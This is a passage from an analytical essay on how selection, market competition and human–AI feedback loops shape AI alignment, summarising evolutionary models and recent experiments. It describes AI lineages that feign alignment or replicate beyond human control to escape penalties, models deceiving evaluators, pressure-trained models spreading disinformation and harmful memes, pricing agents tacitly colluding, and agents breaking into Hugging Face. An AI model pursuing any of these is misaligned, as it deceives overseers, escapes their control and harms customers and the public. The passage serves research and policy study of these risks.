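Besides withholding help, people today can refuse to deploy a system or deny it computing power, which is the kind of control Boudry and Friederich's argument from domestication relies on. A strong enough penalty on self-directed AI makes real compliance the better strategy, as long as evaluators can tell self-directed systems from compliant ones.

However, evaluators sometimes mistakenly punish an instance that complied, and a harsher penalty makes each mistake more damaging. The model also includes lineages that stay self-directed but use resources to look aligned, and others that use resources to replicate outside human control. These lineages avoid the penalty entirely. Above a certain level, a harsher penalty therefore hurts lineages that comply honestly but not those that pretend or escape, and selection favours whichever of those two strategies uses fewer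 resources.

This depends on the pretence always working. If evaluators caught it at least as often as they wrongly punished compliance, and if, penalties aside, pretending reduced the payoff more than complying did, compliance would beat pretence at any penalty.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar result using a different model, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success, selection favours both real ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. This would not solve the problem for insurers, because they would first need an objective test of whether the AI settled claims fairly.

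Alignment produced by penalties can also fade once people lose control of AI replication. Suppose alignment reduces an AI's replication by 5 percent per generation, people stop favouring aligned instances, and 50 AI generations pass in each human one. Within one human generation, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage's size to that of a self-directed rival falls to about 8 percent of its starting value.

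To control AI, people must also remain able to act without it. In an extension of the model, Lo and Zhao suppose that this independence reduces people's offspring by 30 percent in normal times, but that those who rely on AI have none if it fails. With 50 AI generations in each human one, a 1 percent chance of failure per AI generation makes full independence the best policy. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the best level of independence is only 32 percent. More reliable AI therefore leaves people less able to impose penalties, without anyone deciding to give up control. The assumption that people who rely on AI have no offspring if it fails is extreme, but a milder one would favour even less independence.

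### How much depends on the assumptions?

The formula for f*, its thresholds, the results on investment and penalties, and the loss of alignment through dilution don't use the equation for human growth, but the results on targeters and human survival do. That equation assumes, without giving a mechanism, that self-directed AI harms people. If an AI that reinvests its earnings merely grows, as a profitable company may, β₋ could be close to zero and people could survive without any alignment. The equation also measures human welfare by population size, so a growing population that had lost all influence over its institutions would count as a success.

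Independent action matters because a lineage can hedge only if some of its instances help people while others replicate. If all of them take the same action in each generation, selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and full dependence on people, full alignment then requires a targeting accuracy of about 0.994. At an accuracy of 0.95, the aligned share would be zero, compared with 14.6 percent when instances act independently.

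Evidence suggests that copies of a model do behave alike. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions in which at least one failed. Their failures were less correlated when they used different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies, particularly the more accurate models, also tend to make the same mistakes.

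These findings support the idea of shared shocks and cast some doubt on the idea that copies act independently. But copies that respond identically to the same claim may still act differently across a million different claims. If a lineage's policy is to help in one kind of case and not in another, its instances can produce a stable mix of helping and not helping without choosing at random.

The model also requires policies to pass from one generation to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model to prefer owls and had them write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and repeated this for ten generations in three lineages. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their immediate successors did so in 55.6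 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The preference passed through numbers alone, but after the first step the share of answers mentioning owls fell by about a tenth per generation.

If aligned behaviour faded at this rate, selection would probably be too weak to hold it at 14.6 percent. In the worked example, the best lineage's advantage over a wholly self-directed one is only about 0.011 in log growth per generation. The rate may not carry over, because a preference for owls is different from a habit of serving people, and developers normally pass on far more than numbers. The experiment also raises a problem for targeting, because people who judged the tenth-generation models by their behaviour would have missed the preference. Without the standard instructions that had accompanied their training, these models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal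 activity still showed traces of the preference.

Developers also change models on purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from the same family resembled each other, but two models adapted from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child. This suggests that developers keep changing models in the same directions. The descriptions cover details such as licences and languages, so they don't show whether related models behave alike.

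Inheritance may become even less reliable if AI systems design their successors. In Harris's model, reproductive success need not rise over time, and may even fall towards zero, because a system can produce descendants very different from itself. Harris recovers the usual result by assuming that success has an upper limit and that every system has at least a fixed minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Without similar assumptions, f* would describe a policy that lineages can't keep.

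Even the 20 percent in the best case depends on how one defines a generation. Suppose developers train twice as often, so the chance of a shock per cycle halves to 1 percent. If serving people still takes a tenth of each cycle's earnings, the maximum share falls to 10 percent. If that cost halves too, the maximum share stays at 20 percent. Comparing the formula with real AI would require measuring the chance of a shock and the cost of serving people over the same cycle.

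Most of the results on coexistence also assume that AI adopts the best policy immediately. In the worked example, a lineage that has the best policy but starts at a hundredth of the size of a self-directed rival needs at least 400 generations on average to catch up. If each generation takes six months, that is about 200 years, and AI designs will be very different by then. Learning and deliberate redesign could be much faster, but they change AI to do better on whatever measure of success developers use.

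Nobody knows realistic values for most of the parameters. For example, there is no record of how often failures occur that would destroy every AI instance except those people restore. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI depends fully on people. The selected share exceeded what people needed in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. This rose to 99.7 percent when the ranges for shocks, targeting, cost and people's needs were all made more favourable, so we can infer little about the real odds from these figures.

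A reward worth 20 percent of an instance's yield, given in normal generations, raised the original 2.4 percent to 36.4 percent. In practice, customers and firms reward AI every day by paying for it, whereas shocks severe enough to wipe out a whole lineage may be very rare. What these payments favour may therefore matter more than whom people rescue after a disaster.

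## Does competition for customers make AI models better or worse aligned?

Customers give AI developers money, votes and attention, and developers adapt their models to whatever brings these in. In several recent experiments, this kind of pressure made AI less honest or less accurate. But there is a proof that competition among self-interested providers can serve a customer as well as a provider that shares her goals would. The experiments and the proof can both be right, because the customers in the proof know how good each model is for them, and most customers in the experiments don't.

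### Training on what an audience picks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For each task, the model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for an electronic product, a campaign statement for a political candidate, or a social media post about a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the two versions and picked one.

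El and Zou used two training methods, both of which count as learning rather than selection. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like the version that most of the audience picked. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 audience members said.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent, in percentage points, so a gain of 6.3 means that the audience preferred its message 56.3 percent of the time, not that sales rose by 6.3 percent. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

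| Task | Model and training | Gain (points) | Share of harmful messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
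| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97%; populism 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
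| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | Disinformation 1.66% → 3.97%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | Disinformation 7.78% → 6.64%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |

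For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs a gain from one model or training method with harm from another. The 6.3 percent increase in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent, while the 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the gain of 4.9 was Llama's, but the increases in disinformation (22.3 percent) and populism (12.5 percent) were Qwen's, and Qwen's gain was 2.4. The social media figures both come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6 percent.

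The percentages also look more dramatic than the counts. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 percent with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 false pitches in 1,024 to 15, yet Qwen's pitches won hardly any more contests than before. Its false social media posts increased more, from about 17 to 49.

Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate with training. Before training, Llama spread disinformation nearly five times as often as Qwen, and training brought their rates much closer together. Perhaps this audience liked a certain amount of embellishment, so training made Llama embellish less and Qwen embellish more.

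The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful but still produced falsehoods, many of them small. The untrained model's ad for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the ad described the case as made of "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, a model changed a reported toll of at least 78 deaths to 80.

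False claims can explain only a small part of the gains in sales. Llama with text feedback misrepresented 2.60 percent of products. Even if false claims raised the win rate of these pitches from 50 to 100 percent, they would account for 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. A seller could therefore check each pitch against the product description, discard the false ones and keep most of the benefit. But the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they gave sellers no reason to check.

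El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before the model was trained on text feedback and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. This is good evidence that what persuades a simulated audience also persuades people, although the test didn't measure how people respond to false claims in particular.

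The results for harm are less robust. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 2 for the original audience.

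El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen messages might also have made the models less accurate, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

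Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but it paid 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's system prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

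These rules put strong pressure on the population. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, it had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. The average agent began by using about 309 tokens per answer, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round.

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market with fines and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens. A model is more often right when it writes out its working, but this uses tokens, so the prompts that survived in the second market discouraged it. One told the agent that it was "a silent calculator", and another that "Silence is mandatory". In terms of the Price equation, accuracy fell because it had a negative covariance with survival, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy directly.

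In a third condition, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, although with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Rewriting prompts doesn't by itself seem to make agents careless, so selection caused the fall to 10 percent.

The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they couldn't have been scheming to save money. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so safety tests of Claude before and after the experiment would have shown no difference, even though the agents had become nearly useless to anyone who needed a correct answer. The same could happen to insurers that copy one another's cheapest instructions for a claims AI, even if the developer never changes the model.

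The experiment used one model and one type of task, and no market charged for both errors and tokens. The result also depends on buyers paying full price for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note that inaccurate agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but that in some fields people can't or don't.

### When harm doesn't pay

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) did tell agents what was at stake. Ten models acted as investors in internet memes. In each round, a model read about a real event, chose a meme and picked an online community to post it in. It then earned "karma", a score based on upvotes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented fabricated claims about public figures as fact. The instructions warned that posting these could lead to removal.

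When agents were also told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 39 to 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 31 to 38 percent for Mistral Small. This happened from the first round, before the agents had any results to learn from, so neither learning during the simulation nor selection explains the change. The models seem to have started out treating offensive content as profitable.

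In this market the belief was wrong. Sakib and colleagues usually gave harmful memes the highest starting karma, but also a 30 percent chance of removal, which made them the worse bet in every event. In a tournament among the ten models, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes (22 or 23 percent) took the top three places, and the two that chose the most (88 and 92 percent) came last. But the researchers set the payoffs, so the result doesn't show that harm loses money on real platforms. The losing models were also among the smaller ones and may have been worse at the game in other ways.

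The tournament did not include selection, but its results can be used to estimate what selection would have done. On average, the ten models chose harmful memes 46 percent of the time. If investors had then divided their money among the models in proportion to karma, the average weighted by money would have been 41 percent.

The agents chose a harmful meme 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent of the time after a round without one. Sakib and colleagues interpret this to mean that the penalties failed to deter the agents. But agents that often choose harmful memes also have more removals, so they are overrepresented in the 63 percent figure. Comparing each agent with itself before and after a removal would be a fairer test.

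Pressure also changed how the models explained their choices. Without it, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk before every harmful choice, but under pressure it did so before only 43 percent of them. Sakib and colleagues measured this by searching for words from a fixed list, so the result is weak evidence of what the model recognised internally. Still, anyone who relied on these explanations to find harmful choices would have found a smaller share of them under pressure, when they were more common.

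### How rivals' biases can cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user can do well even if no provider shares her goals. In the version closest to an ordinary market, each provider releases a model, and the user compares them all and uses the one that helps her most. The providers care about what she does after consulting it. The proof concerns equilibria, in which no provider would gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

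Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values of the same outcome to the k providers. The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' values, plus a constant c, is always within ε of the user's value:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the condition holds for every action and every set of facts, in any equilibrium the user gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned provider would give her. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 would leave her at most 0.1 worse off.

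Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drugs A and B are each better for half of all patients. Each company values a correct prescription at 1 and a sale of its own drug at 2. Every patient gets one of the two drugs, so the average value to the companies is always the value of the treatment plus 1. The companies' biases cancel, so ε is zero.

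| Model the doctor uses | Correct prescriptions | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model, which always recommends A | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Company B's model, which always recommends B | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| An honest model from either company | 100% | 2 | 2 |

While the doctor uses company A's biased model, company B gets only 0.5. If B releases an honest model, the doctor switches to it and B gets 2. A would prefer its old 2.5, but the doctor won't leave an honest model for a biased one. B could also start with a model only slightly more honest than A's. A would then have a reason to release one slightly more honest still, and so on until the advice was fully honest.

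The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the user is more than 2ε worse off than she would be with an aligned provider. Any provider could then release the aligned model, and she would switch to it. In equilibrium, no provider wants to do this, so each must value the current outcome at least as highly as the aligned one. The current outcome must then also score at least as high as the aligned one under any weighted average of the providers' values. But one such average is within ε of the user's values, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off.

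Having many providers doesn't help if they all want the same thing. If both AI models in the example came from sponsors of drug A, either sponsor would lower its own value from 2.5 to 2 by releasing an honest one, so the doctor would keep getting biased advice. Insurers are in a similar position. Each saves money by refusing claims, so no average of their interests favours paying valid ones. Insurers also want to keep customers, which the theoretical model leaves out, but this makes them fairer only if customers notice unfair refusals.

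A user also needs more than advisers with opposite biases. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge knows that a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3 and consults two AI advisers, one whose goal is a conviction and one whose goal is an acquittal. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. If each adviser behaves as if it were the only one, the prosecution's adviser reveals nothing, because a judge without further information would convict anyway. The defence's adviser reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge would still acquit everyone reported innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, compared with 2 in an equilibrium where the advisers take account of each other.

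To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a model rate 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent providers. The best weighted average had about half the squared error of the best single rewording. With real people's film ratings as the target, it reduced the error by 71 percent. These results are encouraging for cases where providers try to serve the user and err in different directions. They are weaker evidence about commercial interests, which may all bias providers in the same direction.

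The proof also assumes that the user can work out how much each model will help her, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding. El and Zou's customers could not have done it, because they had no way of knowing whether the watch case was silicone.

### Many users and one public model

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different goals. The result still holds if providers can offer each user a separate model and a similar condition applies to each user. The aligned provider that serves as the standard can use only information that all the relevant providers have.

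The result can fail if each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as with a model that anyone can download. Collina and colleagues prove this with two providers and two users. Suppose one of 200 investments will succeed and both providers know which. Each user can pick an investment or stay out of the market. Picking the right one is worth 1, staying out is worth 0.01, and a wrong pick is worth nothing. A blind guess is worth 0.005 on average, so a user without information stays out.

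Provider 1 would like user 1 to succeed, but cares three times as much about keeping user 2 out. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If neither reveals anything, both users stay out and each provider gets three quarters of its best possible result. If either provider reveals the answer in a public model, both users invest and that provider gets only a quarter. So neither provider has a reason to help, and each user gets 0.01 instead of 1. With separate models, each provider would inform the user it favors, and both users would get 1.

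Public models can still work under a stricter condition. Each provider's interests must be a weighted sum of the users' interests, with no negative weights, and providers must be able to share everything they know. Collina and colleagues tested this condition and the looser one on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The errors were roughly 40 percent larger for the stricter condition.

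When everyone uses the same model, a journalist or regulator can test it on behalf of all its users. If each user has a personalised model instead, she has to judge it largely by herself, and she may prefer one that flatters her. The proof leaves out this problem because it assumes that users know what is good for them.

### Has competition improved safety tools?

The policy writer Will Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has already made AI safer, because pressure to release new models gave companies strong incentives to build better ways of aligning them. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that tries to provoke deception, sabotage or sycophancy in another model through realistic conversations, and a third model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such tools that "for the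 first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on".

Misalignment scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell sharply over 2025 while the models became more capable. This decline is evidence against the view that competition always leads firms to neglect safety. A company that sells AI to other businesses has a commercial reason to fix a model that deceives its users or sabotages their work, and automated audits make it easier to find these problems before customers do.

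However, it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Researchers at these companies may also have acted out of their own concern about safety or because they expected regulation. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. Any score also becomes a less reliable measure once developers train against it (Goodhart's law).

Rinehart admits that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few months after the article, and an audit of one model at a time could easily miss that kind of coordination between agents.

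Companies also have stronger safeguards in some areas than in others. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Software that learns not to compete

An AI can also do what its owner wants and still harm customers, if it finds that competing less is more profitable. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) simulates markets in which firms decide how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Language models make these decisions for the firms using their own past results, without access to the formula that sets the price.

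Without communicating, the models kept production low and prices high. The highest prices were either two or three times the competitive level, as Deshpande and Jacobson describe them once as 200 percent of that level and once as 200 percent above it. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the same models made near-optimal decisions against programs that followed standard economic strategies. Requiring only the few largest firms to choose whatever was most profitable given their rivals' recent output brought prices back to the competitive level.

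Some field evidence dates from long before firms used language models in this way. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent adjustments. After adoption, profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

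This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have benefited too. A regulator who examined the software at one station might have found nothing wrong, because the effect depended on what the neighbouring stations used.

Recent American cases have mostly concerned what competitors share through pricing software. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The customers who sued did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another to use it, and the program did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors'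 current confidential data to set rents and from training its models on such data less than a year old. Neither case deals with separate programs that learn to keep prices high by tracking one another's prices, as in the simulation. American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, and such programs may keep prices high without one.

### Can buyers see the harm, and do they bear it?

Suppose an AI that processes claims hastily saves an insurer $30 per customer each year compared with a careful one, but wrongly refuses the claims of 2 in every 100 customers. Each wronged customer who finds out leaves, which costs the insurer $2,000 in future profit. If they all find out, the insurer loses an average of $40 per customer, more than the $30 it saves, so competition favours the careful AI. If only half find out, the loss is $20 and competition favours the hasty one. The break-even point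 is when 75 percent of wronged customers find out, although the hasty AI makes the same errors in each case.

Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets differ in a similar way. In one, the seller paid fines for wrong answers, as if a customer had checked every answer. In the other, no one checked, and accuracy collapsed. For the same reason, competition is more likely to improve an AI that writes software than one that gives medical or legal advice. A customer soon notices when a program doesn't run, but a mistake in medical or legal advice may go unnoticed for years or forever.

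Buyers may also know about a harm and accept it because someone else bears it. If the burst pipe also ruined the ceiling of the flat below, an insurer that refuses to pay for that damage hurts the neighbour, who isn't its customer. The policyholder may know this and still renew because the policy is cheap. Political and social media messages often harm other people in the same way. A campaign may win votes with a false claim while the whole country bears the consequences. Giving buyers better information would do little to prevent such harms.

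Even buyers who see a harm and bear it themselves can't avoid it without a better alternative. Drivers can see petrol prices from the road, and they pay those prices themselves. But if every nearby station uses software that keeps prices high, drivers can't save money by switching, and no station loses business for overcharging.

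## How does the loop change the people in it?

A harmful AI loses customers to competitors only if they notice the harm and care about it, and using the AI can make them less likely to do either. People may adopt its errors, come to like what it does badly, or lose the skills they need to check it. Their changed behaviour then affects how the AI is next trained and what they buy next.

### Bias that people learn from AI

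*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the participants' 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

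Another 50 people did the task with this network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the AI, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the AI, they chose it in 56.3 percent of their first answers, a large effect (d = 0.84). That share rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that trial, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

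The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were unreliable. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, and with labels that noisy, a network can improve its accuracy by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot checked this with random labels, of which 53 percent were "more sad". Nothing in the faces could predict these labels, so the network did best by answering "more sad" every time, which it did. When the labels were accurate apart from the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. If claims data behave similarly, a small bias among an insurer's reviewers would grow most in the cases they find hardest to judge.

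People did not amplify the bias when they took the network's place. Those who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" about as often as that group had, and the people who then worked with them showed no significant shift. Participants also deferred more to AI than to people, changing their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network and 11 percent with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32 percent of disagreements.

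The researchers ran the loop only once in this experiment. They did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

People can also learn from AI to be more accurate. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points shifted their own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had influenced them equally.

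Later experiments confirm that the direction in which people's bias changes depends on the AI. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers in photographs, first alone and then with advice presented as coming from an AI. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes had a weaker influence, but still reversed their original bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people who read a warning about AI errors picked up less bias from a faulty diagnostic assistant.

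It is less certain that such biases build up outside the laboratory. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that they compound from one generation of models to the next, and cites hiring experiments in which people favoured whichever racial group a moderately biased model favoured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across different kinds of question. The two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87 before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that the models had learned their biases from human writing. The correlation then fell to −0.28, when it should have stayed high if forecasters had adopted the models' errors. This is evidence against rapid compounding, but it doesn't prove that forecasters resisted AI, because the mix of questions may also have changed.

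In conversation, the AI may change more than the person does. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people debated a chatbot that disagreed with them. Their opinions moved only 0.12 points more than those of people who just read arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points. A chatbot that gives way like this repeats people's own opinions back to them, and they may mistake its agreement for independent support.

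### Lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this mistake into a mathematical model. Lock-in is the entrenchment of beliefs so that they no longer respond to correction. In the model, N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. Each makes observations that are noisy but correct on average, and each consults an AI that pools everyone's current estimates. The AI discounts people's confidence by a factor λ₁, and people discount the AI's by a factor λ₂. They treat its answer as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinion. The group locks in if

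(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which old confidence multiplies on each trip round the loop. Suppose there are 100 people and both factors are 0.2. The AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 times one person's confidence and passes a fifth of that back to each person, so everyone receives 4 times the confidence they put in. Confidence then grows exponentially while people's own observations accumulate at a steady rate, so new evidence soon has almost no weight. If both factors are 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the returned confidence shrinks towards zero.

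According to the proof, a locked-in group will not settle exactly on the truth, but it may still come close. If 100 people make independent errors of about 10 points each, their average is typically off by about 1 point, so a group that locks in on this average is only slightly wrong. Lock-in is more harmful if people share the same error from the start, or if the facts later change.

A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either, because trust tends to shrink as groups grow, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning people must trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

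Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up near one extreme. But the same model played every part and the simulation added no new evidence, so the result may partly reflect that model's tendencies. Groups that include real people may be more varied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites story-writing experiments in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

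Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

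Qiu and colleagues describe this as "partially supporting" their hypothesis, and say they don't know why diversity dropped. The data also record only what people typed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for business emails will mention fewer moral ideas even if their beliefs haven't changed.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Recommender systems can broaden what each person chooses while making people's choices more alike. Suppose three customers each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads all three to buy coffee as well. Each customer now buys two products instead of one, but coffee, which none of them bought before, accounts for half of all sales.

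*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates shopping based on Amazon purchases. Customers sometimes followed recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves, and the recommender was retrained on their choices. Individual customers bought a wider variety of products, while total demand became concentrated on fewer products.

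*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, revises the first half of that finding. It simulates two years of Amazon shopping and of listening on the music service Last.fm, using eight recommenders. A comparison of the simulations at the end of the two years showed that people who followed recommendations more often usually had more varied habits, especially on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual variety fell month after month, so comparing only the final results made the loop appear to broaden people's tastes while they were narrowing.

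Recommendations can't be the only cause of this narrowing, because variety also fell when the simulated people never followed them. The researchers had assumed that people who choose for themselves often pick popular items or things they have bought before, which narrows their habits even without an algorithm.

The measure of variety can also rate a person as less varied than someone who consumes fewer different items. It is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes all their chosen items equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates. A listener who plays two artists 50 times each scores 0, which counts as perfectly varied. A listener who plays a favourite artist 91 times and nine others once each scores 0.81, which counts as much less varied, despite having heard five times as many artists.

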